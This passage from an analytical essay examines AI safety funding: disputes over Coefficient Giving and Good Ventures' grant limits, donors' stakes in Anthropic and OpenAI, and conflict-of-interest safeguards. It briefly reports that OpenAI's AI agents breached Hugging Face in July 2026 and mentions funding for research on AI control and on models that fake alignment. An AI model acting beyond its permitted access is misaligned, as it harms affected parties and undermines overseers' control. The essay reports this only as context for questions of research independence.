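Tallinn is the clearest source of money for both. His priorities, as Manifund lists them, include certification of data centres, labelling requirements and committees that could veto AI projects. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, but all except about $215,000 depended on matching donations. Freedom Track recommenders accounted for 97% of the total. The Main Track's small contribution is hard to interpret because MIRI's president, Nate Soares,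 was one of its recommenders.

No public rule prevents Coefficient Giving from funding work on a halt. But Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy there when it was still Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that uncertainty about the risks had led the funder to spend mostly on developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than on advocacy for specific measures. This puts campaigners for a halt at a disadvantage, along with campaigners for milder measures.

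Muehlhauser thought that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to action was a lack of political will. But he also thought most concrete progress had come from people who worked for years behind the scenes on things like export controls and companies' safety policies.

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that this quiet work had probably done more harm than good. He thought export controls had worsened the race between the United States and China, and that companies' voluntary policies had delayed laws that would not depend on the companies. He said he was not confident about any of this. A small budget for campaigns is a judgement on their merits if Muehlhauser is right, and a mistake if Habryka is. Even a mistaken budget would crowd out campaigning only if people who wanted to campaign took quieter jobs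 because those jobs paid.

Another critic made the more serious accusation that Open Philanthropy had tried to block people from explaining AI's dangers directly to policymakers. The critic thought the problem had eased over time, and said the funder would probably answer that these people were too inexperienced. Without named cases, outsiders can't check the accusation.

The campaign group PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, and in mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October. In a fundraising appeal, it said that about 200 people applied to volunteer each month and that it lacked money rather than supporters. If these claims are accurate, at least one organisation in this area could have used more money, though a funder might still doubt that more protests would help.

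### What Good Ventures has declined to fund

Good Ventures can refuse grants that Coefficient Giving's staff recommend. In 2024 it stopped funding several small areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It also decided not to fund some new ones, including research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

Habryka argued that the refusals went much further. He was well connected but also an interested party, because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for some of his organisation's projects. He claimed that the funder wouldn't support policy work that was even slightly right of centre, and that an organisation working in an excluded area could lose all its funding. He said several staff had confirmed this to him.

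In November 2024, Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions, writing that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy projects to "several funders". After a reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures and asked about it, he confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the limits were fuzzy but much narrower than Habryka had described, and that Good Ventures already funded work with Republicans, such as the Horizon programme, which places fellows in Congress. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant and got no answer in the thread.

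The funder's own staff said an exclusion existed, but its extent remains disputed. Good Ventures loosened its limits in October 2025 and became willing to consider funding work on digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's long-term future, mostly case by case.

Moskovitz denied that he was only protecting his reputation. He said that every area takes some of his limited energy, which was harder to spare where he lacked conviction. He also said he didn't want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. "But I do want agency over our grants," he wrote. He attributed his apparent power to the shortage of other donors, and said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

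These exclusions differ from crowding out in the strict sense because Good Ventures withdrew or refused funding, which can stop a project even if no one moves to another subject. They were also not clearly rejections on merit, since Moskovitz hoped donors with more conviction would fund some of the same work.

### Whether other donors fill the gap

Muehlhauser wrote that in the previous year his organisation had moved tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. He said those donors declined most of its recommendations but the groups often found money in the end, though he gave no success rate. Habryka guessed that most grants Good Ventures wouldn't make never happened, but added that he wouldn't be surprised if 60% did.

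They also disagreed about what share of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka's median estimate for 2024 was 95%, not counting grants that other donors would have made anyway, and he offered to bet that the share was above 90%. Muehlhauser said 95% was wrong, particularly for his own team. Habryka accepted that the share might be much lower in AI policy.

Later figures allow a rough check of Habryka's estimate. Coefficient Giving reported that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million, while its total giving rose by over 50%. Manifund puts that total at around $1 billion. If that is right, other donors supplied roughly $100 million of about $670 million in 2024, or 15%. The share falls to Habryka's 5% if Open Philanthropy deserves credit for only about 30% of those donors' money. If it deserves credit for half,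 Good Ventures' share would be 92%, which is high enough for Habryka to win his bet but lower than his median. These totals cover all causes, including malaria, not just AI.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities is an example of how a funder's withdrawal can affect a grantee. In the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a member of the organisation reported that another donor, the Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals lacked secure funding. The same person thought the withdrawal had also cost it significant money for research on digital minds, but called this estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money for that research but had no long-term commitments.

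Longview now has a fund for digital minds, so researchers on this subject have a possible donor besides Macroscopic. But rival funders have limits too. In *Podcast: Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka called the Survival and Flourishing Fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. He has since launched a competing platform, Lightcone Commons, though he also helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software.

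### Whether critics lose money

Separately, Habryka's "honest best guess" in 2024 was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz made a grant from Good Ventures less likely, and that criticising Open Philanthropy had a similar but much weaker effect. He cited no case of a critic who had lost a grant for that reason.

In 2024 he also guessed, with much uncertainty, that Redwood Research probably couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy if it tried. But Redwood has since become one of the funder's largest grantees.

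In the 2025 podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka suggested how a funder could suppress unusual work without meaning to. He said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy's staff couldn't easily discuss exceptions with Good Ventures, so a project had to look obviously safe, not just be safe. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided".

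Moskovitz conceded part of this. Relying on Habryka's account of how other people felt, he wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. His concession is better evidence than Habryka's guess alone because Moskovitz is the donor, but he had no independent knowledge of how many people had kept quiet.

Muehlhauser replied that disagreement was normal among grantees. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also wrote that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in their official communications, and that he would like more of this.

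When readers doubted how common such criticism was, Muehlhauser posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. Most of the 32 links on the list, posted in January 2025, were to posts on X, and six were to posts by the same person. Habryka questioned whether the journalists at Vox's Future Perfect had ever received Open Philanthropy's money. They hadn't, and Muehlhauser withdrew the two links to their posts. When Habryka also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and might do so again.

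The corrected list shows that many of the funder's staff and grantees have criticised AI companies in public. Most of the links are to individuals' posts, so the list offers less support for his claim about official communications. It also doesn't address Habryka's claim, which was mainly about criticism of Moskovitz and Good Ventures. And a list of critics who have funding can't show whether other critics lost theirs. Finding that out would require comparing similar applicants who had and hadn't criticised the donor.

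Later events count against the strongest version of Habryka's claim. In *Lightcone Commons*, his 2026 announcement of the platform, he listed Moskovitz as a tentative contributor to its first round. The evaluators included Habryka, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Moskovitz kept full control over his money, but he was willing to work through a platform run by one of his most persistent critics. A less prominent researcher might not expect the same treatment.

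### Why few proposals arrive

Funders often reply that they would pay for more work in neglected areas if good proposals existed. Muehlhauser said this about right-of-centre AI policy. His team had searched for years and found only a few projects that met its standard, although other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available. Habryka didn't believe him. He thought the staff rarely met the people who could do such work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices.

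Funders may receive few good dissenting proposals because potential applicants underestimate their chances. Suppose ten capable people would each start a conservative policy group if they thought they had at least a one-in-three chance of funding. A funder would back half of them, but they have heard that the chance is one in ten, so nobody applies. Its staff then say truthfully that good proposals don't arrive, and everyone else takes this as confirmation that the funder isn't interested.

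A funder can break this circle by being clear about what it will and won't pay for. One reader told Muehlhauser that a funder as important as Good Ventures should state its limits openly, though the reader didn't blame donors for refusing work that conflicts with their values. Someone who cares about an excluded subject might then donate to work on it from the salary of a well-paid job, instead of spending a year seeking a grant that was never possible.

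The change in October 2025 makes it possible to test how much the old limits deterred people. If strong proposals on digital minds and conservative AI policy became much more common afterwards, while those in areas with unchanged rules did not, the earlier shortage was probably due in part to researchers expecting not to be funded. Coefficient Giving could check this with its application records from 2024 to 2026, but it has not published such a comparison.

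## Funders whose wealth depends on AI companies

Some of the largest donors to AI safety own part of an AI company, which gives researchers who hesitate to criticise a donor more reason to hesitate. There may soon be more such donors, because Anthropic's founders and many of its employees have promised to give away stock in the company. Critics say that outside research can't be independent of AI companies if those companies' shareholders pay for it.

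A researcher is independent of a company on a given question if nothing they might find would change the money, jobs, model access or other benefits they later receive from that company or from anyone who profits from it. Few outside researchers fully meet this standard, and many meet it for one company but not another.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest as a real or perceived clash between someone's private interests and their duties. A grantmaker who owns Anthropic shares has a conflict when judging a proposal to test Anthropic's models, even if the shares don't affect their judgment.

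Bias is an effect, a tendency for someone's decisions or findings to favour one side. A grantmaker who owns no shares can still be biased, for example towards the methods their friends use.

A funder has correlated income if its budget rises and falls with the price of AI shares. A donor who keeps all their wealth in a broad stock market fund has little reason to protect any one AI company, but would still have less to give after a crash in AI shares.

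The nonprofit SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, has an obvious conflict of interest when it rates Anthropic. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay on the funding of AI oversight, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on projects that include the ratings. SaferAI has nevertheless downgraded Anthropic three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though Anthropic still ranks first. The downgrades are some evidence against bias, but nobody knows what score a group without these ties would have given.

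### Which donors own AI shares

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in Anthropic. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that the couple had moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle, which would reinvest the returns. She did not name the vehicle, so it may not be their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation had assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, so a $500 million stake would equal about 6% of its assets.

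The stake has probably risen a lot in value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion in November. If the vehicle kept all its shares, they could be worth around $2 billion, which is twice what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

The couple moved the shares into a nonprofit, so they can no longer spend the gains on themselves. They will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so a conflict of interest remains. Most of their fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI. Even without Anthropic, they would have had a tie to an AI developer for at least as long as they held Meta shares.

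In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has said publicly that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

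Some donors to the companies' critics have also tried to invest in the companies. The Omidyar Network helped pay for the study in which Strauss and colleagues accused AI companies of neglecting the harms of deployed products. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes how Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network asked Anthropic whether it would like an investor who cared about its mission as well as the returns. He was too late for one funding round, but then pursued some of the nearly 30 million Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling.

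### What Anthropic's listing could pay for

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The listing let Anthropic's staff and founders turn their shares into donations, though not immediately. The table values all Anthropic shares at $83 each.

| Money | Size | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
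| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $70B | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but it owns the fund and has announced no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $20B | Pledged; many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | about $46B | Promised |
| Co-founders' promise of 80% of their shares | $112B | Pledged, but revocable and not legally binding |
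| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | about $220B | Owned; the foundation plans to spend at least $1B in 2026 |
| Anthropic's gift to San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits | $50M | Pledged through 2027, with the first $500,000 awarded |
| New giving from AI wealth | $37–40B a year | Projected |

The fund holds 5% of Anthropic. Anthropic said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. It also promised that nobody would use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would get the money.

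Outside safety researchers may not get much of the fund's money. Anthropic wrote that it keeps its own safety research inside the company because the work has both public benefit and commercial value. The main example Anthropic gave of what the fund might do was to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. If the fund did pay for outside research, the money would be much more like a company grant than a shareholder's donation, because Anthropic owns the fund outright.

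Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could change AI safety funding more. Many of the company's early staff came from the AI safety community, and about half of all employees take part in its donation programme. Anthropic matches the shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer employees one to one. But much of this money may go to global health, animal welfare or other causes, and employees who put shares into a donor-advised fund, a type of charitable account, have no deadline for donating the money.

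Anthropic's seven co-founders could keep their promise and still have a large conflict of interest. They own about 1.69 billion shares between them, so the 20% they haven't pledged is worth about $28 billion at the listing price. They could also keep control. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a special share gives the founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder who gave away 98% of their own shares would still have a say in how to use those votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

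The OpenAI Foundation's money is tied even more closely to one company. According to AI Coachella Valley (2026), the foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the price set in a March 2026 funding round. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and $1 billion is less than half a percent of the stake's value. Only part of the spending is for AI safety, since the foundation also works on subjects such as disease.

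The projection of $37–40 billion a year in new giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy, and she assumed they would spend 10% of it each year. At 5%, roughly the legal minimum for a US private foundation, the total would be $18.5 billion a year. She also suggested that giving could approach $100 billion a year if the companies doubled in value and donors gave faster, which would take a payout rate of about 13.5%.

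If 5% of the projected $37 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all 13 funders in Manifund's table together expected to give in 2026.

### A budget that follows the share price

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares crash, funders will have less to spend on checking AI systems, perhaps just when the case for checking them is strongest.

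The value of these sums can change quickly. In Anthropic's first days on the stock market, the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match fell by about $12 billion, twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026. They were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share, and about $144 billion at the following Monday's closing price of $87.64.

A fall in AI companies' share prices would come at the worst time if investors were reacting to a disaster caused by an AI system, because the need for outside research would rise as the money disappeared. If shares fell because AI was less capable than investors had hoped, researchers would have less to warn about. Funding that rises and falls with AI share prices can also help, because a boom gives donors more to spend while companies are building more powerful systems.

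*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the field lost roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants when FTX collapsed in 2022. That money came from cryptocurrency, so its loss had nothing to do with whether AI was becoming safer. A fall in AI shares would affect more donors at once, including some a grantee would turn to if another donor had to cut back.

### Redwood Research

A grantee's income can vary widely from year to year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and that it spent $2.9 million that year. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years.

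The fall in revenue may overstate Redwood's loss of funding. American nonprofits usually record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it, so a well-funded group can report almost no revenue the next year. Redwood's filing does not show whether this happened or a donor withdrew. At its 2024 rate of spending, Redwood had enough assets to last a little over two years.

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36,566,000 for work on AI control and on models that pretend to be aligned, according to TNW. The grant would have covered more than twelve years of Redwood's spending at the 2024 rate, though Redwood now has much larger plans. A single grantmaker's decision therefore affected Redwood far more than any likely change in share prices would have.

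In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to examine what had happened. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

It is hard to say which way a conflict of interest would have pushed Redwood. Its largest donors have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and Anthropic had earlier given Greenblatt employee-level access. A harsh report on OpenAI might have sent customers to Anthropic or frightened investors away from both companies. None of this is evidence that the report was wrong.

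OpenAI's role in the arrangement raises a more direct question about independence, because it chose whom to invite and how long they could stay. Redwood would have needed OpenAI's permission even if its donors had held no AI shares. A government accident investigator doesn't need an invitation from the company under investigation.

### Alexander Berger's defence

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defended philanthropy's part in this work in the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without donors, and that governments move more slowly and have found it hard to keep staff at their AI safety institutes. Of the companies, he said "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." He added that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy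 had trained.

This is a good argument for having donor-funded checks instead of none. The complaint about who the donors are remains, because the same organisations could do the same work with money from people who own no AI shares. But such people are hard to find, since few donors outside technology have shown much interest in the field, and a researcher who refused all money linked to AI might have to stop working.

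Smith also asked about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said his organisation, unlike others, had no personal stake in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which works on many of the same subjects and has hired one of his colleagues.

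Berger's description fits Coefficient Giving's funding so far, since Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune has supplied most of the roughly $7 billion it has given away. But Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main organisations expected to channel the new philanthropy. If Anthropic's staff start giving it billions of dollars, the description will become less accurate every year. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come, because individual donors will make their own choices.

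Coefficient Giving could make his claim easy to check by publishing the share of its money that comes from Anthropic stock. Readers would learn more about its independence from that figure than from its legal separation from the company.

### What sponsorship has done in other industries

Medicine has the best evidence on how a sponsor's interests affect research. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues searched three databases for *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018) and found 36 studies of how companies influence what scientists work on.

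Nineteen of the studies compared research topics across sponsors and showed that companies tended to favour work on marketable products and processes. The other 17 used internal documents from industries such as tobacco and food to describe how companies tried to reshape whole fields by paying for research that supported their legal and political positions.

Fabbri and colleagues were mapping the evidence, so they did not calculate an average effect. The comparisons of topics can't separate companies' influence on scientists from a selection effect, and studies of Big Tech-funded AI papers have the same weakness. The internal documents are stronger evidence of intent, but many became public through lawsuits, so they may overrepresent the worst behaviour.

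Lundh and colleagues' *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) examined studies' results instead of their topics. This review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined papers that had compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked, based on 25 papers covering 2,923 studies. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, based on 29 papers covering 4,583 studies.

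The sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks, and did better on blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who got which treatment), so a reader couldn't have found the problem by looking for sloppy work. Sponsors can get favourable results in other ways, such as comparing their drug with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. An AI evaluator could similarly choose a test that a model was likely to pass.

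The comparison with drug companies fails in an important way, because a drug company wants scientists to find that its product is safe and works, while many AI safety donors pay researchers to look for evidence that AI is dangerous. Some of those researchers want governments to restrict it. Open Philanthropy became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, well before Anthropic existed, so the donors' shares in Anthropic can't explain why they took up the subject.

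Still, a warning may cost a shareholder very little if it is general enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares anyway. Shareholders would lose more from a finding that a particular model is too dangerous to release, or from a successful campaign to halt AI development. So if a donor's shares do bias their funding, the bias should appear mainly in what the funded researchers recommend. More money would go to tests and safeguards that let companies continue than to work on stopping them.

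No one has yet measured well whether these funders' financial interests bias their grants. In early 2026, one critic predicted that if they do, funding for groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than funding for the rest of the field within five years. The critic also expected Anthropic shares to supply more than 40% of the field's nonprofit funding by then. Slower growth alone wouldn't prove bias, since funders may think these groups do poor work, but a gap that appeared only after the Anthropic money arrived would be hard to dismiss.

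Many people in the field criticise Anthropic openly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The donors' wealth therefore hasn't silenced the field, but it is unclear from these examples how many of the critics rely on those donors.

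The medical evidence will apply better if funding shifts from Moskovitz and Tuna to Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna are investors who don't run an AI company, whereas Anthropic's founders run one and almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on one. That makes the founders and the foundation more like the sponsors in the Cochrane review, especially when their grantees evaluate the companies' own models.

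### Safeguards

Disclosure is the most common safeguard. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers must list financial interests and close relationships that could affect their work, including partners, close friends and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. Transformer's article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described Coefficient Giving's links to Anthropic and disclosed that Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer. Disclosure lets people decide how far to trust a judgement, but the person with the conflict still makes that judgement.

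After reading a grantmaker's list of potential conflicts of interest, Coefficient Giving's lawyers can recommend disclosing them to the others who must approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or recusing the grantmaker from the decision. The organisation also bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* was therefore wrong to claim that no mechanism exists to stop Karnofsky's ties from influencing grants, though outsiders can't see how well the mechanism works.

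These rules apply to Coefficient Giving's staff, and the public summary does not mention donors' holdings. A grantmaker with a few Anthropic shares may have to recuse themselves, while Good Ventures can turn down a recommended grant even if its founders have an interest in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of shares. A donor can't easily recuse himself from decisions about his own money, but he could promise in advance not to veto grants that concern companies he has a stake in, and publish any exceptions.

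In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling the owner what the trust buys or sells. American politicians sometimes use blind trusts, but no major AI safety funder appears to have announced one. A blind trust would do little to reduce the conflict of interest of a founder who put in a billion Anthropic shares, because the founder would assume the trust still held most of them until the trustee had time to sell.

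Selling the shares and diversifying deals with both the conflict and the correlated income. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, all in AI shares, and gives away 10% of its assets each year. If the shares fall by 60%, its yearly giving drops from $100 million to $40 million. If it had first moved half the money into investments that fell by only 20%, it could still give $60 million. But it would also miss half of any later rise in AI shares, which a donor who expects AI to transform the economy may not want to do.

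Funders can also protect grantees without selling their AI holdings, by committing several years of money at once. A group with three years of funding in the bank can publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about next month's salaries, and it has time to look for another donor. This protection is weaker if the group expects to ask the same funder for a renewal.

Some organisations, such as the Astralis Foundation, avoid money from these funders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR chose to find donors outside the usual network, though it still depends on AI companies for access.

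Anthropic's founders and staff have time to settle such rules before most of the money arrives. Many employees must wait until spring 2027 to sell or donate most of their shares, and the founders may have to keep some of theirs until November 2027. Anthropic has said it will publish more in the coming months about how it will govern its own fund.
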